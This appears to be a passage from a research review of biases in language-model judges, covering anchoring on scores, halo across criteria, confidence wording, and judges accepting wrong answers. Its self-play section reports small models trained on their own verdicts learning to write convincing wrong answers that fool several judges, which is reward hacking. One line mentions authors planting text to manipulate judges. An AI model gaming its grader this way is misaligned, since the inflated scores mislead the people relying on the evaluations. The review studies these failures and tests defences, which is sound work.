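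Both models are very small, and newer frontier models may do better. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models factual questions and supplied numbers that were either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt said that the same numbers came either from a random-number generator or from a reliable source. When the numbers were described as random, GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchor slopes, calculated on a logarithmic scale, while Qwen3-8B's was about 0.95. However, GPT-6.1 could already answer many of Jhang's trial questions, and a model that can already answer a question does not need either kind of number.

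*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the median anchor slope for gpt-oss-120B was zero on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, which the model could not have known. The weighting formula gives similar results at its extremes, since w is 0 when u is 0 and approaches 1 when u is very large. Grading usually lies between these extremes, because the judge can read the essay but can't be certain of the correct score.

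The right weight to give a supplied score depends on the judge as well as the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same source can help a model on questions where the model is weak and harm it where it is strong. A rule based only on the source's reliability was not the best policy for any of the nine models tested. An instruction such as "trust the senior examiner" would therefore be too simple, even if the examiner's reliability were known exactly. Llama-3.1-8B was up to 21 percentage points less accurate than a rational reasoner starting from the same beliefs, and Gemma-4-31B was up to 26 points less accurate.

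### Copying, inference and a change of scale

At least three explanations could account for why a supplied score pulls a judge's own score towards it. The judge may copy the score, because a number in the prompt makes the model more likely to write it again. It may infer that whoever gave the score knew something about the work. Or it may use the score to set its scale. For example, if competent work received a 2, the judge may conclude that the marking is strict and give everything a lower score.

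Each explanation has some support. Qwen3-8B's slope of about 0.95 for numbers described as random looks like copying. Brown and colleagues found that an expert's note had a larger effect than an earlier model's verdict, which fits inference. The rated scripts that brought judges' marks close to the human average seem to have set the scale. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher estimates when the question mentioned a high threshold than when it mentioned a low one. A similar process may explain this result, because a threshold may suggest what range of answers is plausible even though it isn't anyone's estimate.

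A supplied score can also influence a model through more than one process at once. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, but followed the informative source more. So if a score's influence on a grader depends on its source, that doesn't show that all of the influence is reasonable inference.

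*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* looked for the cause of anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B, using ten estimation questions on which the model had shown the effect. The researchers ran the model normally and then with corrupted input, restoring the original internal values at one token and one layer at a time. If restoring a value brings back the original answer, that part of the model carries information that matters to the answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, so the researchers called anchoring shallow.

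That pattern doesn't hold for all models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) compared prompts containing a slot-machine number with prompts containing a string of Xs of the same length. The effect was concentrated in earlier layers in Llama 3.1 8B but in middle and late layers in Qwen2.5 7B. Within each model, about two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors.

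Neither result distinguishes between the three explanations. A model has to process the number before copying it, drawing an inference from it or using it to set a scale, so activity in early layers is consistent with all three. Both experiments also used estimation questions, so there was no work to grade and no earlier marker.

The probabilities of the different scores would be more informative than the average. In an invented example where a judge sees an earlier score of 2, copying and inference lower the average by the same amount but change the distribution differently.

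| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier score | 2% | 8% | 30% | 45% | 15% | 3.63 |
| Copying | 1% | 32% | 22% | 33% | 11% | 3.21 |
| Inference | 3% | 15% | 44% | 34% | 4% | 3.21 |

If a grader copies a supplied score of 2, only the probability of a 2 rises. If the grader instead treats the 2 as a noisy measurement, here with a standard error of 1.5, probability moves mostly from 4 and 5 to 3. Guo and colleagues found that hints raised the probability of the named answer and left the relative probabilities of the others almost unchanged. But both copying and inference would produce that pattern on their questions, because the answers have no order.

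A change of scale could produce a similar distribution to inference, so telling them apart requires another test. An experimenter could add a second student's essay, with no earlier score, to the prompt and ask the judge to grade both.

| Change to the prompt | Copying | Inference about the work | Change of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the number a form number | Pull remains | Pull disappears | Pull disappears |
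| Say that the score was drawn at random | Pull remains | Pull disappears | Pull disappears |
| Give the earlier score as 40 out of 100 when the judge marks from 0 to 5 | No pull towards 2 | Pull towards 2 | Pull towards 2 |
| Add a second essay with no earlier score | Its score may move too | Its score stays the same | Its score moves too |

What a developer should do depends on why the judge follows the score. If the judge is copying the score, following it is an error whatever its source, and the developer should keep it out of the prompt. If the judge is treating the score as evidence, the developer needs to know whether the judge gives it a weight that matches the source's reliability, and whether the pipeline will count the score again. If the score is changing how the judge uses the scale, one badly chosen number could shift the marks of every piece of work in the same prompt.

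## Several criteria scored in one reply

A judge can also produce its own anchor. Many rubrics ask for separate scores for qualities such as coherence, accuracy and style, and developers often request them all in one reply because that takes a single call. As with a list of grades for several essays, each score can then affect the ones after it. For three criteria, the model draws the scores in turn from

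P(s₁ | x), P(s₂ | x, s₁) and P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂)

where x is the prompt, including the work. The first score can influence the other two, but they can't influence it. If the judge would usually give a 4 for coherence but happens to draw a 2, that 2 is in its context when it scores everything else.

Unlike another marker's score, an earlier score in the same reply adds no evidence, because it comes from the same model's reading of the same text. Anchoring on it can also distort the average. If a judge scores four criteria and moves each later score halfway to the first, the first score's weight in the average rises from 25% to (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or 62.5%.

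### Scores that nearly coincide

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, gave an early account of this problem and called it an anchoring effect. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that human experts had scored. GPT-4 scored each summary in a single reply, from 1 to 10 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. The correlation between its coherence and consistency scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores.

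The experts' correlation may be low partly because they gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which left little variation to correlate with their other scores. Even so, GPT-4's correlation of 0.979 is very high, with its coherence score accounting for 96% of the variance in its consistency score.

Even so, the correlation doesn't prove anchoring. If GPT-4's separate readings of coherence and consistency were uncorrelated and equally variable, it would have to move its consistency score 83% of the way to its coherence score to produce a correlation of 0.979. But a general impression of the summary that accounted for 97.9% of the variance in both scores would produce the same correlation, even if neither score influenced the other.

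Psychologists call this kind of spillover halo, meaning the correlation among a rater's scores on separate criteria beyond what the work itself explains. Good writers tend to do well on most criteria, so correlated scores alone don't show halo. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) combined the scores of 12 human raters for 140 English essays, mostly by Asian learners. The raters' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.993 with their scores for complexity and 0.982 with those for logicality. Some of that correlation may be halo too, since the raters had to give the overall score first.

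Language models can also show a halo effect with no earlier score in the prompt. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, asked GPT-3.5 to score texts on one criterion at a time, before and after adding a specific flaw. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 points, but also lowered coherence by 1.16 and informativeness by 0.61. A statement that contradicted the source lowered the non-contradiction score by 3.68 points, but also lowered fluency by 2.80. GPT-4 was even more sensitive than GPT-3.5 to these two kinds of flaw when scoring criteria they should not affect. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and unreliably.

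Stureborg and colleagues also report a comparison that suggests anchoring was not the main cause of the high correlation they found. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.51 between the scores GPT-4 gave one criterion at a time and those it gave four at once, and 0.59 between repeated samples of its scores. Scoring the criteria together therefore seems to have changed the scores only a little more than sampling again did.

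### Two tests and a sharper one

Changing the order of the criteria and scoring them in separate calls can both help distinguish anchoring from a shared impression. In this invented example, a summary reads well but gets its facts wrong. Each cell gives the coherence score, then the consistency score.

| Judge | Separate calls | One reply, coherence first | One reply, consistency first |
|---|---|---|---|
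| Keeps the criteria apart | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Moves both scores halfway to a general impression of 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Moves the second score halfway to the first | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 3, 1 |

Only the anchored judge's scores depend on the order, and only its scores move apart in separate calls.

Real results are harder to interpret. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes the earlier scores, but it also removes anything else that scores in one reply share, such as written feedback. Changing the order of the criteria could change the scores even if earlier scores don't influence later ones, because a judge may give higher scores to whatever comes first in a list.

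A sharper test would fix the first score by starting the model's reply with "Coherence: 2" or "Coherence: 5" and letting the model continue. Comparing the average consistency scores after the two openings would give the anchor slope. None of the experiments in this section did this, so their evidence for a pull towards the first score is indirect.

### Changing the order of the criteria

Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to each of the four places in the list and used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. Tau was 0.400 when the model scored coherence first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The decline is small and not quite steady. It is consistent with anchoring, but we can't tell from a fall in agreement whether the scores moved towards the earlier ones.

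Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* Six open-weight judges scored 96 short stories on six criteria and 400 SummEval summaries on four, using a scale of 1 to 5 and writing no feedback. Xu and colleagues rotated the list of criteria forwards and backwards so that each appeared equally often in each position, then compared each criterion's average scores in its most and least favourable positions.

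| Judge | Stories: average gap | Stories: largest gap | Summaries: average gap | Summaries: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of several averages, since that gap can't be negative. But the effect of a criterion's position in the order was statistically significant in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. A shared impression that stays the same in every order can't explain this effect.

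The pattern differed between models. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored how engaging the stories were 0.52 points above that criterion's overall average when it came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. Anchoring would produce this result if the other criteria usually got lower scores, but a judge that is generous to the first criterion would give a similar one. The regression used for grading sessions could separate these explanations, with the previous criterion's score replacing the previous item's and the score from a separate call as the baseline.

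Xu and colleagues compared averaging scores over different orders of the criteria with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. Varying the order gave a statistically clear improvement in agreement with human scores in 6 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gain was largest for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set of orders.

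Those gains may come from averaging rather than from removing a bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, where repeating an identical prompt gives nearly identical scores, so averaging repeated runs in the fixed order had almost no benefit. Different orders produce different scores, and averaging those scores removes some error even if no order is better than another.

### The order of the score options

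A rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5 is a list, and Xu and colleagues tested whether judges favor certain positions in it. They rotated the descriptions so that each score appeared twice in every position across ten versions of the prompt. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position about 20% of the time.

On the SummEval summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even, at 20.3% and 21.1%. If a rubric lists scores in the usual ascending order, Gemma-3-27B's bias would tend to raise scores and GPT-OSS-20B's to lower them.

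To estimate the size of the preference, the researchers modelled the appeal of each option as

u = γ + β + α

where γ reflects how well the option fits the work, β is the judge's general liking for that score and α is its liking for the place. For Gemma-3-27B, α had a standard deviation of 0.72, averaged over four datasets. Moving an option to a place one standard deviation more favourable would therefore multiply its odds against an otherwise equal option by e^0.72, or about 2. For GPT-OSS-120B, the standard deviation was 0.15, which multiplies the odds by 1.16.

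This preference for a place in a list is different from anchoring, but it can distort anchoring experiments. If a researcher adds a reference answer and reverses the rubric at the same time, either change could move the score. Rated examples may also reduce the preference. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, cut the average standard deviation of α by about a third. Telling the model to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference.

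### Halo in judges and in human markers

*LLM Judges as Raters* examines whether language models show more halo than trained people do. In its main experiment, 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. Each reply contained five scores, for competencies such as argument and command of formal Portuguese. The hypotheses and methods were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before the data were collected.

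To measure halo, the study fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the harshness of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. It then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores for every pair of competencies and averaged those correlations. A positive average means that when a judge scores an essay's argument higher than predicted, it tends to score the language higher than predicted too.

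The preregistered comparison used human raters from a different collection, which contained English essays by American school students. The judges' average halo was 0.264 and the human average was 0.148, a difference of 0.116 that just exceeded the margin of 0.10 set in advance. But the judges and the humans scored different essays on different criteria in different languages.

The study therefore made 7,700 more calls to have judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and the result reversed.

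| Essays | Judges: range | Judges: typical value | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered: Brazilian essays for judges, English for humans | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.26 (mean) | 0.00 to 0.26 |
| Same English essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 (median) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 (median) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set.

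The humans' figures rose sharply from the first comparison to the second, although their scores for the essays hadn't changed. The study fitted the model to the human scores alone in the first comparison, and to the scores of humans and judges together in the second. Because there were many more judges than humans, the second estimate of an essay's quality probably reflected mostly the judges' opinion. If a human liked an essay more than the judges did, all of that person's scores for it would exceed the prediction, and the method would count this as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans. The study treats the question as unresolved. It also acknowledges that the check was run only after the first result was known, and might not have been run if the hypothesis had failed.

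The judges differed much more clearly in severity, which this measure of halo removes. Those differences in severity produced the 219-point gap mentioned earlier. Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Brazilian essays below the human reference on average.

### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

The same study also tested separate calls in an exploratory experiment that it had not preregistered. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays, with a new call for each competency. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

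If the reduction is typical, anchoring contributed at most the half that disappeared, because separate calls also stop the scores from sharing one random draw. The half that remained can't come from earlier scores in the reply, since there weren't any. It looks more like the confusion of criteria that Hu and colleagues found.

Less halo makes a profile of strengths and weaknesses more informative only if the separate scores are also accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate calls improve agreement with people. Twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, the judge chose one response or declared a tie. The researchers measured agreement by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three possible verdicts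 equally.

When the judges gave only verdicts, separate calls lowered the average macro-F1 by only 0.2 points. When they had to write reasons first, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse. The reasons were about twice as long in separate calls, but they matched the human verdicts slightly less often. These were verdicts on pairs, so the results may not carry over to scores.

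Human halo could also hide a real improvement. The annotators in this experiment judged all five criteria for a pair together, so an overall preference may have influenced their separate verdicts. A judge with the same habit would agree with them more often than one that kept the criteria apart. The essays that Bannò and colleagues studied show how strong this effect can be. When GPT-4.1 scored only the writers' willingness to communicate, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.340 with the human scores for that trait. Its scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.910 with the same human scores. Agreement with human scores for a criterion can therefore reward a judge for ignoring the criterion. (A later section discusses whether scoring criteria together causes harm when developers train models on the scores.)

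In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) scored each criterion in a separate call as their main method, to avoid halo, then repeated the work with the whole rubric in one call. Their judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both methods led to the same main conclusions about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers. Those conclusions rest largely on accuracy and on agreement between judges, so halo could have changed without affecting them. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria but raised the cost by much less.

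## Answers and numbers stated in the graded text

The graded work can also contain numbers that influence a judge. Suppose a student's solution to a physics problem refers to a diagram on page 2 and ends with "The ball lands after 4 seconds. I'm certain of this and would give myself 9 out of 10." The judge has to check the 4, which is the final answer. The 9 and the claim of certainty are the student's opinion of the work, and the 2 has nothing to do with its quality.

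Authors sometimes plant text in their work to manipulate a judge, and developers have to treat that as a security problem.

### Words of confidence and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced *EMBER*, a benchmark that tests whether the confidence expressed in an answer affects a judge's verdict. It contains 2,000 model-written answers to factual questions, and people had marked each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added a phrase such as "I am confident that" to one copy of each answer and a phrase such as "I'm not sure" to another, and people checked and corrected the results. Five judge models, given a reference answer in the prompt, then decided whether each version was correct.

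The table shows how often the judges accepted answers written by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers: plain | Correct: confident | Correct: unsure | Wrong answers: plain | Wrong: confident | Wrong: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
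| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Confident phrases didn't raise any judge's acceptance of correct answers, and for three of the five judges they lowered it by more than a point. If the author's opinion pulled the verdict towards it, judges would accept confident answers most often and unsure ones least often. The results look more like a penalty for doubt, with a smaller penalty for any comment on certainty. Part of the penalty for doubt may come from the wording, since a strict judge could read one of the phrases, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as a refusal to answer.

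Human markers hardly reacted to phrases expressing confidence or doubt. On a sample of 100 answers, their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the unsure ones. A marker with a reference answer can check the answer against it, so the author's doubt adds nothing. Without a reference answer, doubt could be useful evidence, but only if the author tends to be less sure when wrong.

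Expressions of doubt had a larger effect when a judge compared two answers. Llama-3-70B chose the answer from the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the experimenters added expressions of doubt to that model's answers.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found a different result for answers graded one at a time. They wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 320 factual questions, in both a direct and a hedged style, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). GPT-4o mini judged all 5,120 answers with a reference in the prompt. It accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

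In Datta and Baitalik's 80-item pilot, GPT-4o mini accepted 95% of correct direct answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. They traced at least part of this gap to unnatural or ambiguous Hindi sentences, and it disappeared once they had rewritten the templates. Clumsy phrasing can therefore easily be mistaken for a bias against hedging, though this doesn't show that the same flaw affected *EMBER*, which used English and human editors.

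The preference for confidence also appeared when GPT-4o mini compared answers to these very easy questions, but it almost never outweighed correctness. When both answers were correct, the judge chose the direct one over the hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs, although the prompt allowed a tie. It chose a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only 2 of 1,280 pairs.

### Self-assigned grades and unrelated numbers

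Neither experiment used numbers, so the results give no anchor slope for statements such as "I am 90% sure" or "I would give this essay a 4". *EMBER* left out numerical confidence because earlier research had found that people struggle to interpret it.

An experimenter could measure anchoring to a score stated in an essay by ending the same essay with either "I would give this essay a 2" or "I would give this essay a 5" and comparing the grades. Two control versions, ending with "This is my essay number 2" and "This is my essay number 5", would show how much of any shift came from the digit alone.

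These experiments don't test unrelated numbers either. In the closest test, by Jhang, numbers described as random strongly affected Qwen3-8B but barely affected GPT-6.1. Those numbers were plausible answers to the questions, though. A page number in an essay usually isn't a plausible score, so it may have less effect.

### Wrong solutions to problems the judge could solve

Evidence that judges agree with wrong final answers dates back to at least 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions. It judged each pair in both orders, making 20 judgments in total. In 14 of them it called a wrong answer correct, including on elementary problems it could solve when asked separately.

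Zheng and colleagues first told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading. This reduced the failures from 14 to 6, but in many cases GPT-4's own working contained the same mistake as the answers it was grading. They then had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and put that solution into the judge's prompt as a reference, which reduced the failures to 3.

The reference came from GPT-4 itself, so it gave the judge no outside knowledge, but this time GPT-4 had produced its answer without seeing the wrong ones. With only ten questions, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 is less likely to be.

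A model's own solution can also be wrong. *No Free Labels* (2025) reports that Inflection AI found many of the reference answers in Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark to be incorrect. *LiveBench* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo, when judging answers to competition mathematics and logic puzzles without an answer key, made errors far too often for practical use.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same generosity in other languages. In tests across three languages, judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit when the prompt contained no reference answer. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. The new verdicts generally agreed with a subset of human annotations, so most of the changes seem to have been corrections.

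A reference helps most when a question has only one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, a judge with no supporting material scored 0.645 and one with the reference scored 0.919. Part of the gain comes from correct answers repeating the reference. On news summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, a judge that saw a reference summary instead of the article did no better than one that saw neither (0.552 against 0.565), and it rejected correct sentences.

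### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

When a judge accepts wrong answers, the model it grades looks more accurate than it is. Let a be the model's true accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

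Subtracting a from both sides gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The first term is the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the correct ones that it rejects. The same judge can therefore overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, also points out. In their example, f is 0.3 and m is 0.1. A model with 20% accuracy would then get a pass rate of 42%, and one with 90% accuracy would get 84%. The two errors cancel at 75% accuracy.

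Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. Chenyu Zhou (2026) derives this bound in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and calls it falsifiable, but it is true by arithmetic, because no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. Zhou's experiments measure how close the gap gets to the bound.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou trained small Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions per round and judged them without a reference answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou calls this self-play because the same model answers and judges. (A later section explains how developers turn scores into rewards.)

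The model had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning suppressed, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the correct answers, which neither the model nor the judge had seen.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |

The gap came close to its upper bound of 0.791, calculated from the starting accuracy. Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones. That gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507, which is about two thirds of the final gap. Self-play added the remaining 0.23.

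To find out whether the answers had changed, Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it the trained model's wrong answers. On a subset of 128 questions, the judge accepted 65% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training and 89% after. For the 8-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 44% to 93%. The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, and they were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

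In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the gap hardly changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

Selection alone can produce a similar gap. Zhou had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then pick the one it rated best. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.588. The share of chosen programs that passed the real tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

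### A judge that commits to an answer first

Suppose instead that a judge solves the problem by itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

The accuracy in Zhou's independence bound has to be the judge's accuracy on the questions that the other model got wrong, which may be harder than the rest. A judge that solves 93% of those questions can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. It will usually accept fewer, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers.

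Zhou compared three ways of using the same Qwen3-4B judge on answers from the trained model.

| What the judge had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure | 71.9% |
| Write its own answer before comparing, with the model's answer in the prompt | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the model's answer | 1.0% |

The first two rows come from the 128-question subset and the third from the full test set. Committing first also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which then accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

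The false-positive rate of 0.719 is far above the bound of 0.07. Zhou concludes that the model's answer had anchored the judge, and uses the excess, Δ = 0.649, to estimate how much information passed from that answer into the judge's own solution. The amount is at least 2Δ², which is 0.84 nats or 1.2 bits, slightly more than a single yes-or-no answer can carry. The calculation assumes that the judge solved the problem and then compared answers, as instructed. If it skipped the solving and accepted whatever looked right, the bound doesn't apply and there was no solution for the answer to influence.

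The rule for accepting an answer changes between the first two rows, although Zhou says they differ only in whether the judge commits first. A judge told to recompute could find the right answer and still give a wrong one a high score, whereas the commit-first rule automatically fails any answer that doesn't match the judge's. The amount of reasoning may matter too. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the blind solver, in a repeat with another model, had extended reasoning and 2,048 tokens. Giving both judges the same reasoning allowance and matching rule would show how much of the improvement comes from the order of the steps.

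The stricter procedure still rejected wrong answers when used as a training signal. When Zhou repeated the self-play with the blind solver's verdict as the reward, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The model's accuracy stayed about the same.

The procedure needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

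### Whether other judges catch the errors

Zhou had four other judges mark the same answers. If the trained model had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different judge should have caught its mistakes. The last two columns give the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so a judge that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones scores 0.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: before | Wrong answers accepted: after | Difference: before | Difference: after |
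|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.311 | 0.086 |

The figures come from the run with the weakest effect. Averaged over three runs, the panel of three accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

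A panel of judges helps less than one might expect because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but here they do so 36.5% of the time (½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³). Zhou proves more generally that if every judge responds to the same signal of plausibility, no voting rule that counts acceptances in an answer's favour can reliably reject the answers that all of them find convincing.

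*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a page by AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports more favorable results for vetoes. It reports that majority voting among judges helped only marginally, while treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it worked much better. But a veto works only if at least one judge notices the mistake, and Zhou's panel, which gave every member a veto, still let through more than half of the wrong answers.

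Training against the whole panel increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. It also increased the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that was not used in training, from 56% to 85%.

### Where the gap is small

The headline gap depends on suppressing the model's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model answered about a fifth of the questions correctly in the restricted format, but 93% correctly as a blind solver. When Zhou let it reason before answering a variant of these problems, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, its accuracy was 0.893 and the gap was slightly negative.

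The judge was still unreliable despite the small gap. In the test with reasoning, it accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play. There were fewer wrong answers to accept, and 0.164 × 0.54 is about 0.09, close to the observed gap. The model's average score would therefore show little wrong, but anyone relying on the judge to catch individual mistakes would miss about half of them.

Benchmark difficulty doesn't predict the gap by itself. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the untrained model reached an accuracy of 0.637 by reasoning and had the same gap of 0.086.

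When Zhou repeated the self-play training with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs inflated the judge's pass rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, and the other two showed no inflation. These are small models, and all the training runs used grade-school math or short factual questions with answers a program can check. The results don't establish how often a frontier model from late 2026 would accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve.

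### Accepting a plausible answer and following a score

Zhou calls a judge "anchored" when it depends on the answer it is shown. This use of the word is broader than in earlier sections, where the work stays the same and only a score beside it changes. Here the supposed anchor is part of the work, so a judge has to respond to it, and replacing a wrong answer with a right one should change the verdict.

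The closest parallel to the wheel of fortune would be a judge whose own calculation shifts towards an answer it has been shown. GPT-4 seems to have done this in 2023, when it repeated the mistakes in the solutions it was grading. Zhou's results are evidence against such a shift. When the judge wrote its own answer with a wrong one in view, the two matched only 1.2% of the time, about as often as when it couldn't see the wrong answer. A shift should have produced many more matches. The judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers had probably either not worked out the solution properly or ignored the result.

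General leniency could explain many of the acceptances too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time, without references, and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. It attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation. Prompt wording also affects leniency. On Zhou's coding problems, Llama-3.1-8B underrated the selected programs by 0.106 under a strict prompt and overrated the same programs by 0.722 under a lenient one.

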